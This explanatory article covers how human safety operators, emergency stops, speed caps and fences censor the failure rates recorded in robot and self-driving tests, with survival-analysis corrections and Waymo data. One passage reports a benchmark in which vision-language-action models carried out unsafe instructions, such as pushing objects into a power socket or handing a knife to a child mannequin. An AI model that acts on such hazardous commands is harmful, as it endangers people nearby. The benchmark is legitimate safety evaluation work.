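# How safety drivers, emergency stops and speed limits censor measured robot failures

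## What a supervised robot test records

Developers test robots and automated vehicles in the physical world long before they trust them there, almost always with safeguards in place. A person stands beside a robot arm with a stop button, or sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car. A fence keeps bystanders away, and software limits the machine's speed. These safeguards prevent injuries and broken equipment, but they also change what the test measures, because they end or soften many failures before anyone sees how bad they would have been.

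A failure rate from supervised operation, in which a safety operator is ready to intervene on the spot, describes the robot and its protection together. This is not a problem while the protection stays in place, but it is often removed, for example when a taxi company removes the safety driver or a factory takes down a fence. The people who decide on such a step want to know how the robot behaves alone, and they have to infer this mostly from evidence of how it behaved under protection.

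### From a robot's error to harm

For example, a robot arm might be clearing a table under the control of a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Told to pick up a plate, the model misjudges the plate's position and swings the gripper towards a wine glass. This is the error, but there is nothing to record yet because the arm may still correct itself. The danger grows as the gripper nears the glass. The operator notices, waits perhaps half a second to see whether the arm will turn, and presses the stop. The event ends there if the arm halts short of the glass. Otherwise the arm hits the glass, which may rock and settle or fall and break, and anyone whose hand is in the way may be injured.

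The same chain of events occurred in a car test. In 2019 the automated-driving company Waymo drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with trained operators behind the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes four occasions on which a Waymo car was slowing for a right turn, signal on, when a car behind tried to pass it on the right. Each time the operator took over. Waymo then simulated what its software would have done without the takeover, and in all four simulations the Waymo car turned and the two vehicles collided. The first mistake was at least partly the other driver's, which is typical of Waymo's data, where nearly all the contacts involved a rule violation or another error by another road user.

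Some time passes between the start of the danger and the intervention. *CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026) examined this interval for a wheeled robot on rough ground. Three annotators watched the video of each run and marked the first frame at which carrying on would lead into the hazard. In at least 64 of 142 test events, that frame came more than two seconds before the person took control. The annotators knew that an intervention had followed, so hindsight may have led them to mark an earlier frame. The log records the robot approaching the hazard but not rolling over, because the intervention "preempts the failure", as Kang and Seo put it.

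A test can record how far a robot got toward a hazardous act, as well as how the run ended. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language-action models instructions that no robot should carry out, such as inserting an object into a power socket. In simulation, they logged an attempt when the gripper came within 10 cm of the relevant object, a commitment when it reached a position from which completion was imminent, and finally completion. On the socket task, a model called NORA reached commitment in 62% of runs and completed the act in 34%. An analyst who saw only how the runs ended would have counted the 28% that reached commitment but not completion as harmless. Those runs fell short because the robot was clumsy, but an operator's stop would also have kept a completed act from appearing in the results.

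### The basic terms

An intervention is any human or automatic action that interrupts or corrects a robot during a test, but the British Standards Institution's vocabulary for automated vehicles, *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), uses the word only for a safety driver's actions to override the automation, which excludes automatic stops. A takeover is an intervention in which a person takes control. A disengagement occurs when a vehicle's automated driving mode is switched off for any reason, even if this averts nothing, as when a driver switches it off to pull into the depot. Schwall and colleagues use the word in this broad sense and note that certain California regulations define it more narrowly.

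Stops are either emergency stops, which a person triggers, or protective stops, which trigger automatically. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2006) defined an emergency stop as a function that averts or reduces hazards and that a single human action triggers. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires it to be available at all times and to override the machine's other functions. A protective stop occurs when, for example, a force limit trips or something breaks a beam in a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening. ISO's draft robotics vocabulary (2025) adds that a protective stop keeps the program's state so that work can easily restart. A protective stop does not necessarily mean that anything dangerous was about to happen. In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two real robot arms, and a protective stop ended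 the trial whenever the model commanded a motion beyond the arm's mechanical reach.

A reset returns the robot and its surroundings to a starting state. Resets between trials are routine, but some experiments also allow them during a trial, where they amount to physical help. In *PEAfowl* (2026), people touch the scene only between trials, and a trial that needs manual correction counts as failed. In *RegHarness* (2026), the operator may put the objects back by hand after a problem and let the arm try the same step again. If the arm knocks our wine glass over, the first protocol records a failure, while the second may still record a success after a retry.

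Each test needs to define failure, which can mean that the robot didn't do its task or that it did something harmful. A robot can do its task and still do something harmful, for example by correctly handing a knife to a small child. Severity is how much harm a failure causes or would cause. Waymo graded its contacts on a scale from the vehicle-safety standard ISO 26262, which runs from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possible critical injuries). S1 starts where the chance of at least a minor injury reaches 10%.

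Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred, and it is the denominator of any rate. Car companies usually count miles, and robotics laboratories count trials. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) instead defines an intervention rate as the share of time steps in each trial during which an intervention is active, averaged over trials. One long stop can raise this rate more than several short ones, so two rates with the same name may not be comparable.

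### What censoring means

Suppose a laboratory tests light bulbs and switches them all off after 1,000 hours. For each bulb still burning, the laboratory knows only that the bulb's life is longer than 1,000 hours. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that observation ended before any failure occurred. The robot arm's test was censored in the same way when the operator pressed the button. The glass was still intact, and no one can tell from the log what would have happened a second later.

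Ordinary censoring does little damage because the 1,000-hour limit is unrelated to the state of any particular bulb, and standard methods rely on this. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) states the assumption for its own data: the cases that drop out at a given moment would have gone on like those still under observation. Safety operators who do their job well break this assumption, because they step in when a failure looks close. It is as if someone unscrewed every bulb in the laboratory that began to flicker. This is called informative censoring, and if the laboratory treated the unscrewed bulbs as ordinary censored bulbs, it would overestimate how long its bulbs last.

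### Three effects of protection

Protection can end an event before its outcome, make the outcome milder, or keep people or hard situations out of the test. Censoring covers only some of these effects.

Takeovers and emergency stops mostly prevent failures that would otherwise have been recorded, and they had a large effect on Waymo's record. Its cars had 20 actual contacts with other objects, including one during a further 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel. Another 27 disengagements led to contact when Waymo simulated the car carrying on. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag were simulated.

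Caps on speed and force typically produce the second effect. ISO sets the "reduced speed" of a robot arm at no more than 250 mm per second. At that speed, an arm that would otherwise move at one metre per second has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy, so a blow that would have smashed the glass may only tip it. The cap also strengthens the first effect, because the gripper takes 0.4 seconds to cross the last 10 cm instead of 0.1 seconds, and more of the operator's stops will come in time. A late takeover can also soften a contact without preventing it. In two of Waymo's 20 actual contacts, the operator had already disengaged, and the simulation showed a moderately worse collision without the disengagement.

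Testers can soften outcomes by choosing what the robot may hit. When Chen and colleagues moved from simulation to a real arm, they used a soft mannequin in place of a child. One model completed the unsafe hand-over in 82 of 100 trials. That count is informative about the robot, but the absence of injuries is not, because nobody could have been hurt.

Exclusion is the hardest of the three effects to notice because it leaves no trace in the log. A takeover is recorded, so a reader can see where an outcome is missing, but a fence produces no entry for the person who would have walked past the arm. Waymo's data come from roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, and its driverless cars did not operate in heavy rain or dust storms, so the data don't include failures that faster roads or such weather might have caused. Software can also exclude events by restricting the robot rather than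 the people around it. The control program in *RegHarness* rejects any command that would take the arm outside its workspace or motion limits, so the arm never carries out a wild swing.

Most devices have more than one of these effects. Safety drivers have all three, since BSI says their job includes keeping the vehicle within the conditions its developer designed it for.

| Protection | Ends the event early | Makes the outcome milder | Keeps situations out |
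|---|---|---|---|
| Safety operator | Takes over or presses the stop | Brakes or steers before a contact that still happens | Leaves the automation off in unsuitable conditions |
| Emergency stop | Halts the machine before contact | Slows it if contact still comes | |
| Protective stop | Light curtain halts the machine before contact | Force limit cuts a contact short | |
| Cap on speed or force | Gives the operator more time | Lowers the energy of an impact | Rules out fast or forceful tasks |
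| Fence or cage | | | Keeps people away |
| Workspace limit | Blocks a movement before it starts | | Keeps the robot away from nearby objects |
| Mannequin or other stand-in | | Turns an injury into a harmless contact | Keeps people and animals out |

### Why testers accept the loss

The main reason is that the missing information would be too dangerous or damaging to collect. No one may let a car hit a cyclist to measure the impact. Waymo says it puts trained operators in its cars to test safely and responsibly, and acknowledges that the outcomes may then differ from those of the same car driving alone. Teams also need to protect their equipment. Kang and Seo point out that one real rollover can end a field campaign. Their training data contain 163 interventions alongside 329 minutes of normal driving, or about one every two minutes. Withholding even a small share of those interventions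 might soon have left the team without a working robot.

The log also records the robot's approach to each hazard. Interventions are far more common than failures, so they give engineers more cases to learn from, and some robots learn from them directly. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, describes a method called HIL-SERL that uses an operator's corrective takeovers in training and reaches near-perfect success on precise manipulation tasks within a few hours. For a team trying to improve its robot, a takeover may be more useful than the failure it prevented would have been.

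### What the recorded rate measures

The recorded rate is still accurate for the conditions of the test. If an arm will always work behind a fence at reduced speed, a test under those conditions measures what its owner needs to know. The same holds for a car that will always carry a safety driver, but the test measures the driver as well as the car. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them, banned handheld phones and watched them for drowsiness, so its results hold for a car with that kind of operator. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that people's ability to supervise also changes with the automation, so the combined rate for car and driver can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with the car. Partly for this reason, it rejects the disengagement rate as an indicator of safety.

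The number is misleading if it is read as a property of the machine alone. Waymo's figures illustrate how wide the uncertainty can be. Counting only physical collisions gives 20 contacts. Counting every disengagement as a failure gives more than 27,000, because Waymo found 27 simulated contacts, in fewer than one disengagement in a thousand. The first count leaves out every collision that an operator prevented, while the second includes a huge number of occasions when the car would have been fine. Waymo adds the simulated contacts to the physical ones to get 47, which is very close to the bottom of that range, and more than half of that total depends on the simulation being right about events that nobody saw.

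## How interventions bias a failure rate

The gap between 20 contacts and more than 27,000 in Waymo's data comes from different assumptions about the moments after each intervention. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when patients leave a study before anyone learns what happens to them. Analysts can use their methods, known as survival analysis, to work out how wrong a recorded failure rate could be and what extra information would correct it.

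### Hazard and censoring

Survival analysis treats the time until failure, T, as a random quantity. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t, so if S is 0.95 at one hour, 95% of runs get through the first hour without failing. The hazard rate h(t) is the rate of failure at time t among runs that have not yet failed. Wang, Li and Reddy (2017), in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, define it as the limit, as the interval Δt shrinks to zero, of

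h(t) = P(t ≤ T < t + Δt, given that T ≥ t) / Δt

The hazard is the failure rate per hour or per mile, and it can change during a run. A robot arm's hazard may be low while it reaches across an empty table and high while it lowers a plate among glasses. If the hazard is constant, its best estimate is the number of failures divided by the total hours of operation.

For each run, the log records when the robot failed or when observation ended, whichever came first, and which of the two it was. The light bulbs and the stopped arm are both examples of right censoring, so called because the unknown failure time lies to the right of the last observation on the time axis.

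The standard way to estimate S(t) from such data is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which dates from 1958. At each moment when a failure occurs, the analyst counts the runs still under way, r, and the runs that fail, d, and computes the surviving fraction, (r − d)/r. The estimate of S(t) is the product of these fractions up to time t. A censored run counts towards r until it ends.

The estimator therefore assumes independent censoring, which a good safety operator violates. In *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model*, Jackson, White and colleagues (2014) define this to mean that the hazard at time t is the same for everyone as it is for those not yet censored. They consider the assumption untestable, and describe its most extreme violation as a participant leaving "because failure is about to occur".

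*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) applies the estimator to the time a robot arm takes to move each object from one bin to another, so the event of interest is a success rather than a failure. The paper treats an attempt as censored if the operator cuts it short or time runs out. It treats an attempt that triggers a safety stop as one that would never have succeeded, which removes the most obvious source of informative censoring. Some informative censoring may remain, because an operator is more likely to give up on an arm that looks stuck than on one that is about to succeed.

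### A hundred runs

Suppose a laboratory schedules 100 one-hour runs of the table-clearing arm. The arm works for the full hour in 75 runs and fails in 5, and the operator presses the emergency stop in the other 20. The failures and the stops each happen after half an hour on average, so the arm has worked for 75 + 2.5 + 10 = 87.5 hours. The naive failure rate is 5/87.5, or 0.057 per hour, which is one failure every 17.5 hours.

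Suppose that 12 of the 20 stopped runs were about to fail. Without the operator, there would have been 17 failures in roughly the same 87.5 hours, because each of the 12 runs would have lasted only a moment longer. The rate would then be 17/87.5, or 0.19 per hour, about one failure every five hours. The naive rate was too low by a factor of 3.4.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator makes the same mistake. Say the failures came at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, and the operator stopped four runs just after each one. The arm was then still working in 100, 95, 90, 85 and 80 runs at the five failures, and the estimate of survival to one hour is

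99/100 × 94/95 × 89/90 × 84/85 × 79/80 = 0.945

This gives a 5.5% chance of failing within the hour. If we count the 12 runs that were about to fail as failures when they were stopped, and spread them as evenly as possible over the five stopping times, the chance is 17.6%.

The gap is this large because the estimator applies the average rate of 0.057 failures per hour to the time the stopped runs had left. That time totaled ten hours, so the expected number of failures was about 0.6, but in the example there would have been 12.

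Interventions can also make the estimated failure rate too high. Jackson and colleagues point out that patients sometimes leave a trial because they are getting better. Similarly, a nervous operator might stop the arm whenever it moves quickly across an empty part of the table, where it rarely fails. The remaining runs would then be the riskier ones.

Analysts can correct for some of this if they know what prompted the stops. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes a common method, inverse probability of censoring weighting. If poor light makes both stops and failures more likely, the method gives extra weight to the runs in poor light that nobody stopped, so that they stand in for the stopped ones. Analysts need a record of everything relevant that the operator reacted to. They also need some comparable runs that continued, and there are few of these when the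 operator is good. For example, an attentive operator stops nearly every run in which the gripper is 2 cm from the glass and still moving.

Newer machine-learning methods need a similar assumption. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) uses data collected under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. It assumes that survival time and censoring time are independent once the context and the action are known. A safety operator often reacts to something missing from the recorded context, such as a slight wobble of the gripper.

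### Why more data of the same kind cannot help

A stop both ends the observation and prevents the failure. Statisticians call two events competing risks when one prevents the other. The classic example is death from different diseases, where someone who dies of pneumonia can no longer die of heart disease.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered an animal exposed to several causes of death. For each cause he imagined a potential survival time, the age at which the animal would die if that were the only cause. An experiment reveals only the shortest of these times. The "net" survival probability is the chance of surviving to a given age with one cause acting alone. Experiments measure "crude" probabilities, the chances of surviving to a given age and then dying of a particular cause when all the causes are present. Similarly, a supervised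 robot test gives crude probabilities for failures and stops, while anyone planning to remove the operator wants the net probability for failures.

Tsiatis proved that the crude probabilities do not determine the net ones. For any crude probabilities an experiment produces, a model with independent survival times reproduces them exactly, and so do infinitely many models with dependent times. More data of the same kind would not help, because the result holds even when the crude probabilities are known exactly. So when a model that assumes independence fits the data well, the fit is not evidence of independence.

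Suppose two laboratories have identical logs, in which 75 runs finish, 5 fail and 20 are stopped, all at the same times. In the first laboratory, a faulty fire alarm goes off at random, and the operator stops the arm each time. In the second, the operator stops the arm only when it is about to fail, and catches four out of every five failures. The arm's true failure rate is about 5 failures per 87.5 hours in the first laboratory and 25 per 87.5 hours in the second, five times as high. A reader can't tell the two laboratories apart from the times in the log, but probably could from video of the seconds before each stop.

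In a numerical example from Tsiatis, the chance that one potential survival time exceeds a and the other exceeds b is exp(−λa − μb − θab), where θ sets the strength of the dependence. True net survival for the first cause is then exp(−λt), but assuming independence gives exp(−λt − θt²/2). With λ and θ both at 0.1, true survival to age 5 is 61%, while the calculated figure is 17%. Assuming independence exaggerates the danger here because animals with a long potential survival time for one cause tend to have a short one for the other. With a good safety operator, the two times are close together, so the same assumption understates the danger.

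The data still limit the possible answers. In *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, Bedford and Meilijson discuss the same problem for a machine that can fail in two ways, and credit Peterson with the tightest bounds that hold at any single time. For the hundred runs, the probability that the unprotected arm survives the hour lies between 75%, if every stopped run would have failed, and 95%, if none would. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 94.5% is almost at the upper bound.

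Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, recommend reporting a robot's rate of bad outcomes as a range when interventions leave some outcomes unknown. If k of n episodes end in a known bad outcome and m end in an intervention with the outcome unknown, the true fraction of bad outcomes lies between k/n and (k + m)/n. In their example, 500 episodes with no known bad outcomes and 12 interventions give a range from 0 to 2.4%. This range covers only those 500 episodes. If all 12 would have ended badly without intervention, the underlying rate could be as high as 3.9%, at 95% confidence. They also warn that calling an intervention precautionary does not show that the robot would have been fine without it.

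One partial way around Tsiatis's result is to use extra variables, such as light or speed. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which these variables allow analysts to recover the net probabilities. The conditions apply to particular families of model, including proportional hazards models, in which each variable multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor. An analyst would have to assume that such a model describes both the robot's failures and the operator's reactions, and the log alone provides little evidence for that.

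### A correction for takeovers

The missing information is how many of the interventions prevented a failure. For a car, let C be the number of crashes observed, D the number of takeovers and M the number of miles driven by the automation. Let q be the share of takeovers that would have ended in a crash if nobody had intervened. Without the operator, the C crashes would still have happened, and a further qD crashes would have followed from the takeovers. The corrected rate is therefore

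rate = (C + qD) / M

The same formula applies to the hundred runs, with hours in place of miles. C is 5, D is 20 and q is 12/20, which gives 17/87.5.

Suppose a fleet has 3 crashes and 5,000 takeovers in one million miles, and q is the fraction of takeovers that prevented a crash. The observed counts allow any rate from 3 crashes per million miles, if q is 0, to 5,003, if q is 1. At q = 0.001 the rate is 8, so five of the eight crashes the car would have had alone are missing from the record. The unseen crashes outnumber the three observed ones once q exceeds 3/5,000, or 0.0006. In Waymo's simulations, slightly fewer than one disengagement in a thousand was followed by contact, so values of q this small are realistic.

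The bounds account only for missing outcomes. Chance adds a separate uncertainty, which is large with only three crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of observed crashes runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 per million miles.

The formula also assumes that analysts can sort events cleanly into C and D. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examined California crash reports and classified 26 of them (17.9%) as involving cars that had been disengaged and were under manual control. If an analyst excludes such crashes as human driving, the count omits some that the software may have helped cause. An analyst who includes them in C must not also count the preceding takeovers in D. If an operator takes over and brakes hard, and the car behind doesn't stop in time, C includes a crash that the takeover caused and the automation might have avoided.

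The value of q also depends on the time limit. Without the takeover, a car might crash within two seconds, or ten minutes later for an unrelated reason. Yang and colleagues recommend fixing the length of the episode before classifying outcomes, and the same rule makes sense for q. Simulation is the usual way to estimate q, and *RESCUE* (2026) does something similar for robot arms by restoring a saved state and continuing from there.

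D and q are also linked, because both depend on how readily the operator takes over. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* notes that some takeovers are unnecessary, for example when the operator doesn't trust the car with an unfamiliar traffic pattern or finds the ride uncomfortable. If a more nervous team doubles D to 10,000 and none of the extra takeovers prevents a crash, q falls from 0.001 to 0.0005. The corrected rate is still 8, although the same car now has twice as many takeovers per mile. Sometimes neither the car nor the operator notices a danger, and nothing comes of it. These lucky escapes aren't counted in C or D. They don't bias the formula, because the unlucky cases end in crashes and are counted in C, but when C is as small as 3 it depends heavily on luck.

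### What a sample without crashes can rule out

A team could estimate q by examining some of the takeovers in detail. Suppose it picks 500 of the 5,000 at random, works out what would have happened without each takeover, and finds no crash. This would not prove that q is zero, because the other 4,500 could still include takeovers that prevented a crash.

If the true share is q, the chance of finding no crash in n takeovers is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−nq) when q is small. This chance falls to 5% when nq is about 3, because e⁻³ is 0.0498. So if q were above 3/n, the sample would have had at least a 95% chance of including a crash. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand: if an event does not occur in n cases, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n.

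With n = 500, the upper limit for q is 3/500, or 0.006, so the 5,000 takeovers could include up to about 30 hidden crashes. That would make the rate 33 per million miles instead of 3. The exact limit is slightly lower, at 28, because the team has examined a tenth of the takeovers. For 99% confidence, the 3 in 3/500 is replaced with 4.6, which raises the limit to about 46.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask first how thorough the search was, and the same question applies to takeovers. If the simulation misses half of the crashes that would have happened, 500 simulated takeovers without a crash count as only about 250, and the limit on hidden crashes doubles to about 60.

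The sample also has to be random. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The variance in monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce for Waymo, and about three times for Pony AI. Disengagements seem to come in clusters, perhaps after a software update or on a new route, so we could learn very little about the rest of the year from 500 takeovers in a single quiet month.

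A team with limited time can improve on a random sample by sorting the takeovers by how dangerous they looked. It might examine all 300 that involved hard braking or a nearby pedestrian, and a random 500 of the other 4,700. The team then has an actual count for the group where crashes were most likely. But even if none of the 500 would have ended in a crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 28 crashes among the 4,700, so sorting improves the estimate more than it lowers the upper limit.

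### Miles that drop out of the test

Interventions also bias the denominator. Operators often drive the hardest stretches themselves, such as chaotic junctions, construction sites or roads in heavy rain. Those miles are missing from M, and any crashes the automation would have had there are missing from C.

Suppose the automation in a service area would average 2 crashes per million miles on easy roads and 50 per million on hard ones. Over 900,000 easy miles and 100,000 hard miles, it would average 6.8 crashes. If operators drive 80,000 of the hard miles, the automation drives the other 920,000 miles and averages 2.8 crashes, or about 3.0 per million miles. The recorded rate is then less than half the true rate for the service area, even if no takeover prevented an imminent crash.

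The q formula doesn't correct for this. An operator who switches the automation off 200 metres before a difficult junction adds one takeover to D, and a simulation of the next few seconds will correctly show the car driving safely along an ordinary road. The estimate therefore leaves out the junction, which the automation never had to handle.

A better remedy is to estimate a separate rate for each kind of road and weight each rate by that road's share of the miles the car will drive alone. In the example, this gives the correct rate, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8. But the hard roads have the least data. In 20,000 hard miles the automation would have one crash on average, with a 37% chance of none. If it has none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 150 crashes per million hard miles, three times the true figure. If the operators drive every hard mile themselves, there is no data for estimating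 the automation's crash rate on hard roads.

Yang and colleagues give a similar example for robots. A robot works in four kinds of situation, with success rates of 98%, 95%, 86% and 94%. When the share of work in the third and hardest kind rises from 5% to 20%, mostly at the expense of the easiest, overall success drops from 96.2% to 94.25%. The failure rate rises by about half, although the robot's success rate in each kind of situation is unchanged. Removing a safety operator can shift the mix in the same way, because the robot then has to handle the situations the operator used to handle.

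Dividing failures by even a crude measure of exposure, such as miles driven, is much better than comparing raw counts. In Pan and colleagues' data, Waymo had the most disengagements, with 224 compared to Zoox's 58. But Waymo had only 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles, while Zoox had 0.593, the highest rate of any company. These rates adjust for how far each company drove, but not for where it drove.

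A stop can also remove exposure within a single run. If the table-clearing arm reaches the wine glasses only in the last ten minutes of an hour-long run, a run stopped after half an hour never includes them. Dividing failures by hours then averages the easy early part of the runs with the few dangerous late minutes. The Kaplan-Meier estimator handles this better because it compares late failures only with the runs that lasted that long, but it is still valid only if the stops are unrelated to coming failures.

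### Trying different values of q

Since the log doesn't determine q, an analyst can do a sensitivity analysis, which means calculating the result for a range of values of q and seeing which conclusions hold throughout. Jackson and colleagues developed a version for a trial that tracked HIV infection among 821 women in Tanzania. The trial's researchers observed 55 infections, but they lost contact with 142 women and stopped following another 165 who became pregnant. Unprotected sex can lead to both pregnancy and infection, so the women who left may well have been at higher risk.

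Jackson and colleagues' method assumes that the hazard jumps by a chosen amount at the moment of censoring. The analyst fills in the missing infection times at random under that assumption, repeats this many times, combines the results, and then starts again with a different jump. A jump of zero is the same as independent censoring. The data provide no information about the size of the jump, so subject experts have to decide which values are plausible.

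A robot can require a very large jump. For 12 of the 20 stopped runs to fail in the remaining half hour, their hazard would have to be about 32 times the naive rate. In reality the danger would mostly be concentrated in the next second or two. For takeovers it is simpler to vary q directly, as here for the fleet with 3 crashes and 5,000 takeovers in a million miles:

| q | Hidden crashes | Crashes per million miles | How to read this value |
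|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | No takeover prevented a crash |
| 0.0006 | 3 | 6 | Half of all crashes are hidden |
| 0.001 | 5 | 8 | One takeover in a thousand prevented a crash |
| 0.006 | 30 | 33 | Upper limit after 500 clean checks |
| 0.1 | 500 | 503 | One takeover in ten prevented a crash |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,003 | Every takeover prevented a crash |

It helps to find the value of q, the share of takeovers that prevented a crash, at which a decision would change. If the company will remove the operators only at a crash rate of 10 per million miles or lower, q must be no higher than 7/5,000, or 0.0014. The 500 clean checks are too few to show this. The company would need roughly 1,600 clean checks, on takeovers drawn at random, to be 95% confident that no more than seven of the 5,000 takeovers prevented a crash.

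One could instead give q a probability distribution and calculate an average. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that when failures are few, the result depends heavily on the starting distribution, which people often choose for mathematical convenience. It suggests stating only a limited belief and assuming the least favourable distribution that fits it. A team that is 80% confident that q is at most 0.001 can be 80% confident that the rate is at most 8. But the team can't put a useful limit on the average rate, because the remaining 20% of the probability could lie anywhere up to q = 1.

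Comparisons between cars are just as sensitive to q, the fraction of takeovers that prevent a crash. Suppose that in a million miles car A has 3 crashes and 5,000 takeovers, while car B has 6 crashes and 500 takeovers. If q is the same for both, A is safer when q is below about 0.0007 and B is safer when it is above that. But q probably differs between them. B's operators may intervene less often because they wait until a crash is close. If q is 0.01 for B and 0.001 for A, the corrected rates are 11 crashes per million miles for B and 8 for A, so A could be safer despite having ten times as many takeovers.

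## Why safety operators take over at different moments

Two people supervising the same car can produce very different logs if one takes over at the first odd movement and the other waits until a collision looks likely. So q, the fraction of takeovers that prevent a crash, depends on the operator as well as the car, and changing the staff can change the recorded failure rate as much as changing the software.

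### Discrimination and caution

Before the outcome is clear, the operator of the table-clearing arm has to decide whether to take over. Signal detection theory separates this decision into two parts. Discrimination is how well the operator tells real danger from harmless oddities. Caution is how readily the operator acts on a suspicion. It sets the takeover threshold, the level of perceived danger at which that operator intervenes.

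Suppose a car has 1,000 alarming moments during a test, and 20 of them would end in a collision without intervention. Operator A takes over 200 times and prevents 19 of the collisions, while Operator B takes over 40 times and prevents 15.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 200 | 40 |
| Collisions prevented | 19 | 15 |
| Needless takeovers | 181 | 25 |
| Collisions recorded | 1 | 5 |
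| Share of takeovers that prevented a collision (q) | 9.5% | 37.5% |

Both columns describe the same car. Counting takeovers makes it look five times better with B at the wheel, while counting collisions makes it look five times better with A.

A and B judge danger about equally well and differ almost entirely in caution. Suppose perceived danger follows a bell curve across the harmless moments and another of the same width, but centred higher, across the dangerous ones. The distance between the centres measures how well an operator tells the two kinds of moment apart. In standard deviations it equals z(h) − z(f), where h is the share of dangerous moments at which the operator takes over, f is the share of harmless ones, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A takes over at 95% of the dangerous moments and 18.5% of the harmless ones, which gives 2.5. B's shares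 are 75% and 2.6%, which gives 2.6. A takes over once perceived danger is 0.9 standard deviations above the average for harmless moments, while B waits until it is nearly 2 above.

The correction from the previous section, C + qD, works for both operators if each has the right q. It gives 1 + 19 = 20 collisions for A and 5 + 15 = 20 for B. But an analyst who estimates q from A's takeovers and applies it to B's log gets about 9 collisions, and one who applies B's q to A's log gets 76. An estimate of q from one team is therefore unreliable for another team's log, even when both teams test the same car.

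The best threshold for taking over depends on how much worse a collision would be than a needless takeover. If it would be 99 times as bad, an operator who wants to do the least harm should take over whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. When a collision would do less harm, it makes sense to wait longer. Operators may therefore let a robot get closer to a mannequin than to a child.

### What the operator expects the robot to do

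Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, turned similar ideas into a model that robots can use to learn from takeovers. A person usually has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the model compares the action the person would take with the action the person expects from the robot. The probability of a takeover is

P(takeover) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

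where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c stands for the effort of intervening. In practice c works like a takeover threshold. If the person's own action is better by 2 units, the probability is 84% when c is 1 and 16% when c is 3. The stakes enter through the values. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter, and a person is more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic.

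Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on ten people supervising a real robot arm, which had to push an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box. The participants first watched three of the robot's attempts, then took over whenever they liked, and intervened at a rate of about 30–40%. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model accounts only for the current moment, although people often wait to see whether a robot will recover, and that it assumes people accurately predict what the robot will do.

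*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people take over in response to a stall rather than a single bad move. Eight people with experience of remote-controlling robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, in 24 runs totalling about 200,000 time steps. The researchers separately trained a reference program to estimate, at each step, how close the arm was to success. Just before a takeover, the arm's latest action was about as good as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps was slower.

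A rule based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the interventions in held-out test data, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad actions. But only 17.5% of the interventions predicted by the stalled-progress rule happened. The instructions may also explain part of the result, because participants were instructed to step in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. Nothing could break in the simulation, and people may respond differently to danger. For example, a robot arm moving quickly toward a wine glass hasn't stalled, but a person might still stop it.

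Many of these takeovers did not improve on what the robot was doing. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, and in 30% of the takeovers the arm ended up further from its goal. A takeover is therefore evidence that someone was dissatisfied with the robot, but not necessarily that the robot was about to fail.

### Novices and experts watching the same robot

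Experience changes what people expect from a robot. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* by showing 27 people the same four recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. In each run the robot eventually got into difficulty, for example by getting stuck in a narrow tunnel. Participants could intervene once per run by giving the robot a new point to drive to. Everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened, so any difference in timing came from the participants.

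The novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. The more experienced participants tended to give the robot time to free itself, and one with intermediate experience said they waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem by then. A log of the novices' runs would therefore include more that ended before the robot failed, and the same software would seem to get stuck less often.

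Jiang and colleagues then ran the simulation forward from each intervention and compared the area the robot explored with the area it covered without help. Interventions by the intermediate and experienced groups helped, while those by novices made no significant difference. In one of the four runs, the robot did better alone than with human help. The participants' confidence did not predict whether their group's interventions helped. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices gave themselves 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8 and the intermediate group 4.2. A company may therefore learn little by asking its operators how sure they were that a takeover was necessary.

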